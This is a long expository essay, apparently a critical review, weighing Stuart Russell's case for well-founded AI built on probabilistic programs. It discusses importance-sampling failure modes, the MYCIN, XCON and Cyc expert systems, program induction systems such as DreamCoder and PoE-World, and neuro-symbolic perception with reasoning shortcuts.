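For programs with continuous variables, *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, 2022) describes GuBPI, a tool that runs a program on ranges of values instead of single numbers. It calculates upper and lower limits that are guaranteed to contain the true posterior and that converge to it as the ranges shrink. The amount of computation can grow quickly, because dividing each of 20 variables into ten ranges gives 10²⁰ combinations. The limits can still be useful for checking faster methods on small problems. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) reports that those limits exposed wrong results from the widely used language Pyro on a program with a loop.

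### Learned proposals

The main difficulty with sampling is finding a good proposal, and a neural network can learn one. Developers run the probabilistic program many times to generate pairs of worlds and evidence, then train the network to predict the world from the evidence. At run time the network quickly generates plausible worlds, and the model's weights correct for its mistakes:

weight = p(world, evidence) / q(world | evidence)

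Suppose the model gives a 10 per cent posterior probability of a pedestrian behind a parked van, but the network proposes one only 1 per cent of the time. Rescaling gives each world with a pedestrian a weight of 0.10 / 0.01 = 10, and each world without one a weight of 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. Out of 1,000 samples, about ten contain a pedestrian and have a total weight of 100, while the other 990 have a total weight of 900. The estimate is therefore 100 / 1,000, or 10 per cent, which matches the posterior even though the network's proposal probability was too low by a factor of ten.

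This arrangement suits well-founded AI because we can know what the system is calculating without understanding the network. The model alone determines the right answer, and the network only affects how long the system takes to reach it. The same holds for MCMC, where the acceptance rule in step 3 corrects for any proposal that lets the chain reach every world.

But the correction works only on worlds that the network proposes. If the network gives pedestrians a probability of exactly zero, no number of samples will fix the error. If it proposes a pedestrian once in a million samples, about 999 in every 1,000 runs of 1,000 samples will contain no pedestrians and give an estimate of zero. All the weights in these runs are equal, so the variance test doesn't detect the error. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a better test, which measures the largest single weight's share of the total, but it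 would miss this error too. They acknowledge the weakness and give a similar counterexample.

The eᴰ rule is misleading here too. The divergence is only about 1.06 nats, so the rule implies that three samples are enough. But the rule requires the logarithms of the weights to cluster around their average, and here one in ten worlds drawn from the true posterior has a weight of 100,000, while the rest have a weight of 0.9. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found that as problems get harder, the estimate converges to the right value if and only if the weight of a world drawn from the target, divided by the number of samples, tends to zero. In the pedestrian example, this requires far more than 100,000 samples.

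Training makes this failure more likely in unusual situations. The network learns to match the posterior on average over the evidence that the program generates, so a poor guess about evidence that appears once in a million simulations has almost no effect on training. Developers can reduce the risk by drawing some samples from the original program instead of the network. If the program's prior probability of a pedestrian is 2 per cent and a tenth of the samples come from the program, 1,000 samples will include about two pedestrians even if the network never proposes one. Mixing the samples in this way also puts a known limit on the weights, but in large models that limit can be too high to help.

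### Faster computers and other reasoners

Inference software has become much faster. In 2016, Swift, the BLOG compiler by Wu and colleagues, ran 12 to 326 times as fast as other systems. More recent work uses graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many simple operations at once. *Optimising Density Computations in Probabilistic Programs via Automatic Loop Vectorisation* (Lim, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that automatically converts loops in Pyro programs into operations on whole arrays. The converted programs run 1.1 to 6 times as fast as those produced by an existing conversion method, and often use less GPU memory. *GPU-Accelerated Belief Propagation for Program Analysis* (2025) presents a GPU library for belief propagation, in which neighbouring variables repeatedly exchange probability estimates. Belief propagation is exact on tree-shaped networks but generally has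 no error bound on networks with cycles.

These gains help with models that are already feasible, but they don't change the exponential growth. Where sampling takes eᴰ samples, a system that runs six times as fast can handle only 1.8 more nats of divergence in the same time. Even Swift's best speedup, a factor of 326, adds only 5.8 nats. A better proposal, or a model with a simpler structure, can reduce computation far more.

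Defenders of Russell's proposal can reply that no general reasoner avoids this difficulty, because the hardness theorems apply to the problem itself, whatever machine is used to solve it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues even assume that NP-hard problems have no small circuits, including circuits built separately for each size of problem. A trained neural network is such a circuit, so under this assumption no network of moderate size can answer all these queries accurately, however it is trained, and neither can people.

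This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorems favour neural networks, but it is less convincing as a defence of probabilistic programs in practice. A network does most of its computation during training and then answers each question in a fixed time, so it may give good answers to typical questions before a general-purpose sampler has finished. The reply also gives up part of the original promise, because if every reasoner must approximate, nobody can work out what a well-founded agent will do from its model alone. The model still has the advantage of defining a right answer, so engineers can compare an approximation with exact results on small problems, as the check on Pyro did. A network trained end to end can usually be checked only against what happens in the world.

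Designers could also make safety independent of accurate inference. A car might slow down unless it has a proven bound showing that the risk ahead is acceptable, so a failed computation would delay the trip instead of endangering people. The car's usefulness depends on how often it can compute a bound in time to avoid slowing down.

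## Expert systems and the difficulty of writing knowledge down

A system can only reason with a model that somebody has supplied. NET-VISA's developers could take much of their model from a century of seismology. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers took on the more ambitious task of turning human specialists' knowledge into rules that a computer could apply. They called the resulting programs expert systems. A few worked very well, but expert systems were hard to build and maintain. That difficulty is the main historical reason to doubt that anyone could supply a general-purpose AI with explicit knowledge.

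### A MYCIN rule at work

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the bacterium. It began with 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, explains how it used them. This is the substance of its rule 37, which applies when nobody knows for certain what the organism is:

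```
IF   the stain is gram-negative
AND  the shape is a rod
AND  the organism is aerobic
THEN it is one of the Enterobacteriaceae   (0.8)
```

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to 1 (certain) that the expert who supplied the rule chose to express its strength. The doctor's answers can have certainty factors too. Suppose the stain is certain (1.0), the shape is fairly clear (0.8) and the organism is probably aerobic (0.6). MYCIN then does the following:

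1. It takes the lowest of the three numbers, 0.6, as its certainty that all the conditions hold. If any of them were 0.2 or lower, it would drop the rule.
2. It multiplies 0.6 by the rule's own 0.8, which gives the conclusion a certainty of 0.48.
3. If another rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of, say, 0.5, it combines the two with the formula X + Y(1 − X). The result is 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74.

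MYCIN chose its rules by working backwards from a goal. To decide whether a patient needed treatment, it had to determine whether any organism was causing significant disease. Under one rule, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body was probably doing so. MYCIN had no rule for inferring where the sample came from, so it prompted the doctor for that information. The doctor could type "WHY" to see the reasoning that had led to the question. Half a century ago, MYCIN already had the kind of openness that Russell wants from well-founded AI.

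### MYCIN against the doctors

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose the cases. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

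| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most specialists approved | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5–62.5% | 3–5 of 10 | 0–1 each |
| Fellow in infectious diseases | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| The patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

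The study shows that a few hundred readable rules could match a good specialist on a hard task. It doesn't show that MYCIN was better than one, because its lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings out of 80. The patients' own doctors also covered every treatable cause, but they prescribed several drugs at once to do so, often when one or none would have been enough.

The uniformly low scores reflect disagreement among the specialists. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the raters chose penicillin alone. The other four raters would have added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. The test was also easier than medical practice in one important respect, because a person had already examined each patient and written down the relevant facts. Yu and colleagues called for trials in a clinical setting, but MYCIN never went into routine use.

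### XCON and the cost of keeping up

XCON, originally called R1, did go into routine use. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold VAX computers to order, and a typical system had about 90 components. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes how his program took a customer's order, added or replaced parts to make it complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. DEC's factories used it regularly from January 1980. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, DEC had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

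But DEC kept changing its products. After seven years XCON had about 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly twelve every working day. The product knowledge was too much for one person, so DEC divided the rules into modules that different specialists could maintain. DEC eventually designed a new rule language and began rewriting the whole system in it. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change.

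### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of the field, thought that an expert system's power came mainly from its knowledge and much less from its method of reasoning. The National Bureau of Standards (1982) quotes his definition of such a system as a program for problems that need "significant human expertise". *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits him with the term "knowledge engineering", for the work of getting an expert's knowledge into a program. He called this step the bottleneck because engineers had to do it by hand, through long interviews and repeated corrections, which limited what anyone could build. At least four difficulties contributed to the bottleneck.

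Experts often can't state what they know. A doctor may see at a glance that a patient is seriously ill without being able to list the signs. When experts do state their rules, they may contradict each other, as the meningitis specialists did. DEC's experts also disagreed about the best way to configure a computer, and somebody had to settle the disagreement before anyone could write the rule.

Rules also interact. MYCIN's designers wanted each rule to be independent, so that they could add one without checking the others. But an expert told them that he would ask about a certain kind of skin lesion only if he already suspected the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, and that finding the lesions would make him more confident. The resulting rule had *Pseudomonas* in both its condition and its conclusion, which would have sent the program into a loop. Shortliffe describes a procedure that prevented this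 by holding such rules back until MYCIN had tried all the others. Longer loops, in which A leads to B, B to C and C back to A, needed another procedure. Most pairs of rules don't interact, but 500 rules make about 125,000 pairs, and XCON's 6,200 rules make about 19 million.

Rules also accumulate exceptions, each of which is easy to write once somebody has thought of it. One MYCIN rule recommends clindamycin for infections with *Bacteroides*. Another excludes clindamycin if the patient has meningitis. Tetracycline is also on the list of drugs for *Bacteroides*, but doctors avoid giving it to young children and pregnant women. Patients can also be allergic to a drug or have failed to respond to it before.

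Knowledge that has been written down also goes out of date. MYCIN's figures for which drugs killed which bacteria came from Stanford's laboratory, so another hospital would have needed different ones, and Stanford would have needed new ones as resistance spread. Legal expert systems are even harder to keep current, because legislatures amend and repeal laws at unpredictable intervals. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, blamed these changes for limiting the practical use of expert systems in law.

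Some programs were given the basic principles of a subject and worked out the rest, which might avoid the need for so many special rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, reported that these programs were usually too slow for large practical problems, and that only researchers used them. Practical systems mostly relied on ready-made tactics from experts, which are quick to apply but give no guidance in a case the expert didn't foresee.

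### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that people can't be in two places at once. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge by hand in a formal logical language. Two years later he estimated that it would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He hoped that Cyc would then know enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

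Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, Cyc had by then taken about 2,000 person-years of work and cost about $200 million, and it contained some 30 million statements. That is about six times the labour and 120 times the number of rules Lenat had expected. To stop the statements from contradicting each other, Cyc's engineers divided them into contexts, so that vampires don't exist in one context and Dracula is a vampire in another.

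Lenat's company, Cycorp, found paying customers, including a hospital that used Cyc to turn researchers' questions into searches of its patient records. But Cyc could never read text well enough to replace entering knowledge by hand, and nobody has shown that it has anything like a person's general common sense. Cycorp kept most of the system private, so outsiders have few measurements of it. One comes from Project Halo, in which Cycorp and two other teams each formalised about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook in the early 2000s. The programs could answer a fair share of new questions from an exam for advanced high-school students, but formalising the text cost about $10,000 a page.

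### What better semantics repaired

Unlike the components Russell proposes, the certainty factors in expert systems never had a sound semantics. Shortliffe presented them as an alternative to conditional probability, and MYCIN had doctors enter whole numbers from −10 to 10, partly to discourage them from thinking of the numbers as probabilities. If two rules relied on the same laboratory result, the formula in step 3 would count that result twice, turning two conclusions of 0.8 into 0.96 without any new evidence. When several rules referred to their own conclusions, as the *Pseudomonas* rule did, the final number could depend on the order in which MYCIN ran them, so the rules had no meaning independent of the computation. In 1986 David Heckerman showed that certainty factors had a consistent probabilistic interpretation, but only under strong assumptions about which pieces of evidence were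 independent.

Probabilistic models fixed this. In Pearl's burglar alarm example, suppose that burglaries and earthquakes occur independently, each on 1 per cent of nights, and that the alarm rings if and only if at least one of them happens. When it rings, the probability of a burglary rises to about 50 per cent. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability falls back to 1 per cent, because the earthquake fully explains the alarm. The rule "if the alarm rings, conclude burglary (0.8)" cannot take this into account, and its author would have to add an exception for earthquakes, another for power cuts, and so on. In a Bayesian network the correction follows from Bayes' rule, so better semantics removes some of the work of writing exceptions.

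Using a probabilistic model doesn't remove most of the difficulty of writing knowledge down. Someone still has to realise that earthquakes set off alarms. XCON didn't use certainty factors, and Cyc relied mainly on logic, so both projects struggled to acquire and maintain knowledge for reasons that had little to do with uncertainty. A probabilistic model can even require designers to specify more. If a yes-or-no variable has ten yes-or-no parents, its full table needs 1,024 probabilities, though designers can often use a simpler formula or estimate the numbers from data, as NET-VISA's developers did.

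Defenders of structured systems point out that the old ones are still in use. In a footnote to his Senate testimony, Russell says that rule-based systems survive in business intelligence software and in the rules that commercial databases execute. He is right, but these are mostly rules that a company made up itself, such as who may approve a payment, so it doesn't have to discover them and it knows when they change. Their survival is some reason for optimism about narrow systems, but not much reason for optimism about general ones.

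In his interview with ERR Novaator, Russell compared today's enthusiasm for language models to the enthusiasm for expert systems in the mid-1980s. Some researchers kept working on neural networks then, and he said that large language models wouldn't exist today if they had given up. He thinks the older methods deserve the same patience now. This is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't show whether the bottleneck will be overcome.

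His better reply, from his 2022 essay, is that science is itself a body of structured knowledge that people learned from data. Science shows that explicit knowledge can grow very large and cover much of the world. But scientists took centuries to build it, and they wrote it for readers who already had common sense. Project Halo's costs show how much work remained even after somebody had written the textbook.

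### Language models as authors

The newest reply is that language models can write the knowledge down. In 2025 Yujia Hu, Shrestha Ghosh and colleagues extracted 100 million simple factual statements from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by asking about one thing, then about everything its answers mentioned, and so on. This cost about $14,000, or roughly a hundredth of a cent per statement. Cyc cost nearly $7 per statement, but its statements include general rules, which are much harder to write. *Mining the Mind* (2025), a study of the collection, found that its accuracy was significantly lower than earlier benchmarks had suggested, and that inconsistency was a major problem.

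*FormalMATH* (2025) measured how accurately language models do a more demanding kind of drafting, translating mathematics problems into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. Software discarded translations that Lean couldn't read, that other language models judged unfaithful, or that an automated prover could refute. Human experts then reviewed the translations that had passed all these checks and kept about 72 per cent. Small slips are enough to change what a statement means. For example, if 3 and 5 are declared as natural numbers in Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0.

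Those models date from early 2025, and current ones probably do better. But the experts could compare each translation with a mathematics problem that was already precise, and no such original exists for a rule about when pedestrians step off the kerb. Language models can also write whole executable models, which developers can test against data, but a single fact or rule usually needs a person or a trusted source to confirm it.

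That moves much of the bottleneck from writing to checking. If people spent one minute on each of the 100 million statements from GPT-4.1, they would need about a thousand person-years, half of what Cyc took. They could check a sample instead, but that would tell them only roughly how many statements were wrong, not which ones. Other language models could check them all, though models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. And someone reading a list of drug rules won't notice that the rule about tetracycline and pregnancy is missing unless they already know there should be one.

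## Learning the model instead of writing it

If a computer could find the rules in data, people wouldn't have to think of them first. In program induction, the computer searches for a program that explains the data, favouring simpler programs. Program induction aims to learn a model's structure as well as its probabilities, whereas NET-VISA's developers wrote the structure themselves and estimated the probabilities from historical records.

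### How to score a program

The Bayesian version treats every program in some language as a hypothesis:

P(program | data) ∝ P(program) × P(data | program)

This is Bayes' rule without the division by P(data), which is the same for every program. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A common prior for a program L bits long is 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves it. If one program is 20 bits longer than another, which is less than three characters of ordinary text, its prior is 2²⁰, or about a million, times smaller. It must then assign the data a probability about a million times higher for the two programs to be equally probable.

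A longer program can overtake a shorter one with little data. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails. One program treats the flips as fair and gives each sequence of n flips a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. Another program is 20 bits longer, so it starts out 2⁻²⁰ times as probable, but it makes the flips alternate and gives this sequence a probability of 1. The two programs are equally probable after 20 flips, and after 30 the longer one is 1,024 times as probable. If the next flip breaks the pattern, the alternating program's probability drops to zero, and a still longer program that allows occasional errors may take over.

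A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Sorting a list takes one word in a language with a built-in `sort` and many lines in a language without one, so whoever designs the language partly decides which programs count as simple for the learner.

### Handwritten characters from one example

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes the best-known success, a system called Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) that learns a new handwritten character from a single image. BPL represents each character as a small probabilistic program for drawing it. The program builds strokes from simple pen movements, places each stroke in relation to earlier ones, and simulates an unsteady hand and the spread of ink. To learn a character, BPL searches for the programs most likely to have produced the image.

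In the main test, people and machines were shown one character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time.

| Who or what chose | Error rate |
|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Network designed for one-example learning | 8.0% |
| BPL without what it had learned about how drawings of a character vary | 11.0% |
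| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |
| BPL limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% |

BPL had learned from 30 other alphabets. With only five, its error rate was still about 4 per cent, while the standard network's rose to between 22 and 24 per cent. When judges compared new drawings by BPL and by people, they correctly identified BPL's 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

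The comparison somewhat favoured BPL, which learned from recordings of pen movements as well as images, whereas the networks had only the images. The researchers had also supplied the general form of the program, with its strokes and joins, so BPL only had to fill in the details. That is reasonable for handwriting, because people know how characters are made, but it leaves much of the modelling to the designers.

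*The Omniglot challenge* (2019), by the creators of the character collection, reviews later work. It reports real progress on learning from one example, but the progress was hard to measure because other researchers had made the test easier. Most used characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart than characters from the same alphabet. According to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021), BPL had until then held the record on the harder version of the test among systems that didn't train on artificially altered copies of the images.

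### Why good programs are hard to find

The formula scores a program but doesn't help find it. There are up to 2ᴸ programs of L bits, so each extra bit doubles the number to search.

Networks have even more possible settings, but training can improve them in small steps. Programs rarely allow this because, as Russell told ERR Novaator, a small change usually breaks them. In the two rules for connected Go stones, for example, deleting the condition about colour makes the program group black and white stones together. The condition is either present or missing, so it can't be improved gradually. Russell therefore asked about more robust languages, in which code could change continuously while its performance kept improving.

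Researchers in program induction have mostly tried to make the search smaller. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that extends its own programming language as it learns. It repeats three phases:

1. It tries to solve a set of tasks, each with a few examples. A neural network suggests which programs to try first.
2. It looks for pieces of code that recur in its solutions and adds the most useful ones to its library as new functions.
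3. It writes random programs with the enlarged library, runs them to create practice problems, and trains the network to guess the program from the problem.

The second phase uses the same preference for short programs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a routine takes 60 bits to write out and 5 bits to call by name. If ten solutions use it, writing it out each time takes 600 bits, while defining it once and calling it ten times takes 110. If only one solution uses it, defining and calling it takes 65 bits instead of 60, so it isn't added to the library.

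One of DreamCoder's 109 list-processing tasks was to sort numbers. DreamCoder eventually found a program that takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The search took less than ten minutes. The program needs five calls to functions in DreamCoder's library but 32 calls in the original language, where Ellis and colleagues calculated that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. The library makes programs shorter, and the network reduces the number of options to consider at each step.

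This is an impressive reduction, but DreamCoder needed a suitable set of tasks, including some easy enough to solve with its initial functions. Data for most real problems also contains mistakes, and a single mistake in the examples for a list task would have ruled out the right program, because DreamCoder accepted a program only if the program reproduced every example exactly.

*Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2019) handled noisy data with a much smaller language. For measurements over time, its programs combine a few components, such as a straight-line trend, a repeating cycle, random noise and a sudden change. The system uses Metropolis–Hastings sampling to move from program to program, changing both the components and their numerical parameters. Saad and colleagues proved that, under stated conditions, the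 distribution of the programs it visits converges to the correct posterior.

Saad and colleagues collected 60 programs that modelled monthly airline passenger numbers between 1948 and 1960. About 97 per cent of the programs contained a cycle or a sudden change, so users could estimate the probability of such a pattern by checking the program text. The system's forecasts had the lowest error on five of seven data sets. Saad and colleagues call it competitive on the other two, but that overstates its result on wheat prices, where it came fifth of six methods and its error was 50 per cent higher than that of a straight line.

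The method also slowed down quickly as the number of measurements grew. With 150 to 180 measurements, its forecasts stopped improving after about ten seconds, but with 1,000 they were still improving when the time limit ran out. The proof covers only programs in the small language, which cannot describe aircraft, passengers or prices.

### World models written by language models

A language model can often write a plausible program on the first attempt because it has learned from a great deal of human code. This makes it possible again to search for programs in general-purpose languages. A natural approach is to have the language model propose programs and use data to select among them.

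Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used this method to learn the rules of two Atari video games. A language model saw short stretches of play and wrote many small Python programs, each describing one regularity, such as that a player who touches a skull dies. The system turns each program's prediction into a probability distribution by adding some noise. It then multiplies the distributions together, with a weight w for each program:

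P(what happens next) ∝ p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × p₃^w₃ × …

Suppose a player can only stand still or move left. One program gives moving left a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2. If both weights are 1, the combined probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69 per cent. If the second program keeps making bad predictions and its weight falls to 0.1, the combined probability rises to 89 per cent. Because the weights are continuous, the system can adjust them with the same kind of method that trains networks, and it deletes programs whose weights get too low. This partly answers Russell's question, because a bad program no longer breaks the whole model, though each small program is still as fragile as any other.

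Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave the system less than a minute of play from each game and let it practise for up to 3,000 steps. A planner then used the learned model to choose moves. They compared the system with WorldCoder, which has a language model write one program for the whole game, and with PPO, a standard way to train a network by trial and error. The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a positive score means the player reached a key.

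| Player | Pong | *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing the moves itself | −20.0 | 0 |
| PPO after 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| PPO after 20 million steps | +17.0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned far more from a little data than the other methods, and it reached the key in a rearranged version of *Montezuma's Revenge* that it had not been trained on. But it still lost badly at Pong, which PPO mastered with enough training. In a separate count, its planner succeeded in only five of nine attempts at *Montezuma's Revenge*. On random frames from that game, the model predicted the whole next frame correctly 31 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for WorldCoder. The language model may also have had prior knowledge of these well-known games, although that knowledge didn't help when it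 chose the moves itself.

In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a new probabilistic program for each situation. Each situation was a short story about tug-of-war, canoe races or biathlons, followed by questions about how strong the athletes were and who would win next. The language model translated the story into observations and questions, listed other relevant facts, worked out how they depended on each other, and wrote the program. Ordinary Bayesian inference then produced the answers.

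In the hardest experiment, 20 people added details of their own, such as an energy drink or a pulled muscle, and 20 others judged the results. The programs' answers matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other. The same language model did clearly worse when it answered directly or reasoned in words first. It sometimes let one surprising defeat outweigh all the earlier evidence that an athlete was fast. The programs avoided this because they weighed all the results together. In the biathlon stories, though, the programs had no clear advantage. The language model was Llama 3.1, from 2024, and Wong and colleagues say their method still needs to be compared with leading reasoning models.

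Here the system kept the first program that ran and returned an answer. It never used data to choose between programs by comparing P(data | program). One program multiplied an athlete's strength by 1.3 after an energy drink, a number the language model had made up. Some programs also contradicted their own descriptions. In stories where a pulled shoulder should have weakened an athlete in later matches, the programs often got the timing wrong until the researchers supplied ready-made functions for handling time. The goal was to match human judgements, which can also be wrong.

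Delgrange proposes adding a formal check. A language model would write a world model in PRISM, a language for probabilistic model checkers. The checker would test the world model against a specification and return any counterexample, and the language model would then revise its program. He reports no experiments. The check would also have a serious weakness, because a world model that leaves out forklifts will pass a test for collisions more easily than one that includes them. The robot would have to discover the forklifts by collecting more observations, preferably from a distance.

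### Whether anyone understands a learned program

A learned program has semantics as exact as those of a hand-written one, but that doesn't mean anyone understands it. PoE-World's model of *Montezuma's Revenge* has more than 4,000 lines of code, and it covers only how things move, not what they look like. Each of the small programs that make up the model is readable, but none determines a prediction alone, because others can outweigh it. To work out what the model predicts when a player jumps near a ladder, someone would have to find every program about jumping, ladders and falling, and account for all their weights.

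A preference for short programs doesn't guarantee clarity either. Programmers sometimes compete to write the shortest code for a task, and the winning entries are notoriously hard to read. DreamCoder's library made its sorting program much clearer, but a system that selects only for length does not specifically favor the concepts a person would use.

Language models usually choose names that people recognise, which helps readers but can also mislead them. One of the programs in Wong and colleagues' experiments defines `inexperienced_canoe_racer` as someone whose effort and strength are both low, so a strong beginner who tries hard would not count as inexperienced. Readers can see the mistake in the definition, but if they read only the name, they will misunderstand any result that depends on it.

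Even a short, clear program can be wrong outside its data. The airline programs describe steady growth with a yearly cycle, and nothing in the records from 1948 to 1960 indicated that air travel would fall by more than half in 2020.

The preference for simplicity makes this problem worse for rare dangers. Suppose a robot has crossed a corridor many times from Monday to Thursday and never met a forklift. In one program, the corridor is always clear. Another program adds an exception for forklifts on Fridays and is 20 bits longer. Both fit the data equally well, so the formula makes the longer program about a million times less probable. If the simpler program instead gives a 1 per cent chance of a forklift on any day, and the longer one predicts a forklift every Friday, it would take three Fridays with forklifts to make the two equally probable. Designers can avoid this by giving such exceptions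 a higher prior, but only if they think of them, which was also the difficulty with writing rules by hand.

Engineers can measure how well a program predicts new data, and prove facts about its behaviour, without knowing anything about the opaque language model that wrote it. Russell's comparison with science applies here too, because scientists don't reject an idea because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists didn't need to understand how his brain had produced the daydream, and they accepted the structure because it explained the evidence.

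This is right for whatever the checks cover, but beyond that the author still matters, because many programs may pass the same checks and the language model determines which of them people see. Saad and colleagues' sampler can eventually reach any program in its small language, but a language model may never propose a program with forklifts, and scoring can't select a program that was never proposed. A language model that someone had tampered with could also add a special case that does harm only in circumstances no test covers.

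Readable code gives engineers some defence against planted special cases. They can run the program on all the data, list the lines that never ran, and have someone examine each one. They can't make a comparable list for an ordinary network, because nearly all of its weights usually contribute to every answer. This method won't find things the program leaves out. It also won't find a wrong number in a line that runs all the time, such as the 1.3 for energy drinks, though data might correct it.

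These checks also assume that the program's inputs are correct. PoE-World learns from a list of objects with their positions and speeds, not from the pixels on the screen. Other software supplies this list, and it was so unreliable that Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair that software by hand for each game.

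## Whether a neural perception module breaks the chain of assurance

A skull in an Atari game looks much the same every time it appears, but a car's vision system has to detect pedestrians who are wearing raincoats, pushing bicycles or half hidden behind vans. Russell's design uses a trained network for this, and the structured model draws its inferences from the network's output.

Engineers can prove a sorting program correct because they can write down what it means for a list to be in order. Nobody has written a comparable definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A small colour image of 360 by 200 pixels has 216,000 brightness values, and if each value has 256 levels, there are about 10^520,000 possible images. People can label a few million of them, but those examples don't amount to a specification. Sanjit Seshia and colleagues at Berkeley, in their work on "verified AI", advise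 engineers to specify what the whole vehicle must do, such as never hit anyone, instead of specifying the network. The proof then has a clear conclusion, but assume-guarantee reasoning still needs some guarantee about the network to reach it.

### Labels or proposals

In the simplest design, the network takes an image and gives the structured model a label, such as "pedestrian, probability 0.98". The model never receives the image, so it can't use the image to correct a wrong label that the network gave a high probability.

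A generative design includes the image in the probability model:

P(scene | image) ∝ P(scene) × P(image | scene)

Here a network only proposes scenes that might explain the image. As with other learned proposals, the model's probabilities correct the network's mistakes, provided the network proposes the right scene often enough.

This looks much better for assurance, but somebody has to supply P(image | scene), and for a city street that would almost certainly be another unexplained network, whose errors would change the answer. The robotaxi company Waymo has a generative model that produces realistic camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses) (Waymo, 2026). Waymo uses it to simulate driving, which requires convincing images but not accurate probabilities, whereas inference requires both. Suppose a generative model draws coats slightly wrong, so that each of 10,000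 pixels counts against the true scene by a factor of only 1.01. If the model treats the pixels as independent, together they count against the true scene by a factor of about 10⁴³, and the model will confidently reject a pedestrian who is there.

### How DeepProbLog adds handwritten digits

Most existing systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning use labels. One of the best known, DeepProbLog, extends the probabilistic logic language ProbLog. In ProbLog, the line `0.8::temperature(low)` means that the temperature is low with probability 0.8 (an example from Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues). DeepProbLog allows a neural network to supply that probability.

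The standard demonstration is to add two handwritten digits. For each image, a network gives a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. The rest of the program is essentially one rule:

```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B.
```

X and Y are the images, A and B are the digits they show, and Z is the sum. To find the probability of a sum, the program adds up the probabilities of all the pairs of digits that produce it:

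P(sum = s) = Σ P(first = a) × P(second = b), over all a and b with a + b = s

Suppose the network assigns the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5, and the second a probability of 0.9 of being a 5 and 0.1 of being a 3. The probability that the sum is 8 is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Trainers only have to supply the correct sum. If it is 8, they adjust the network's weights to raise that sum's probability above 0.74, mostly by increasing the probability of "3 and then 5". The network can learn to recognise digits this way without a label for each image, which saves a great deal of labelling. The program always applies the rules of addition correctly to whatever digits the network outputs.

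### Right answers from the wrong concepts

The digits the perception module reports may still be wrong. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review research on reasoning shortcuts, in which a system gets the right answers from concepts with the wrong meanings. In one of their examples, the training data has only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. But given a 2 and a 4, the program that adds the digits will answer 7 instead of 6.

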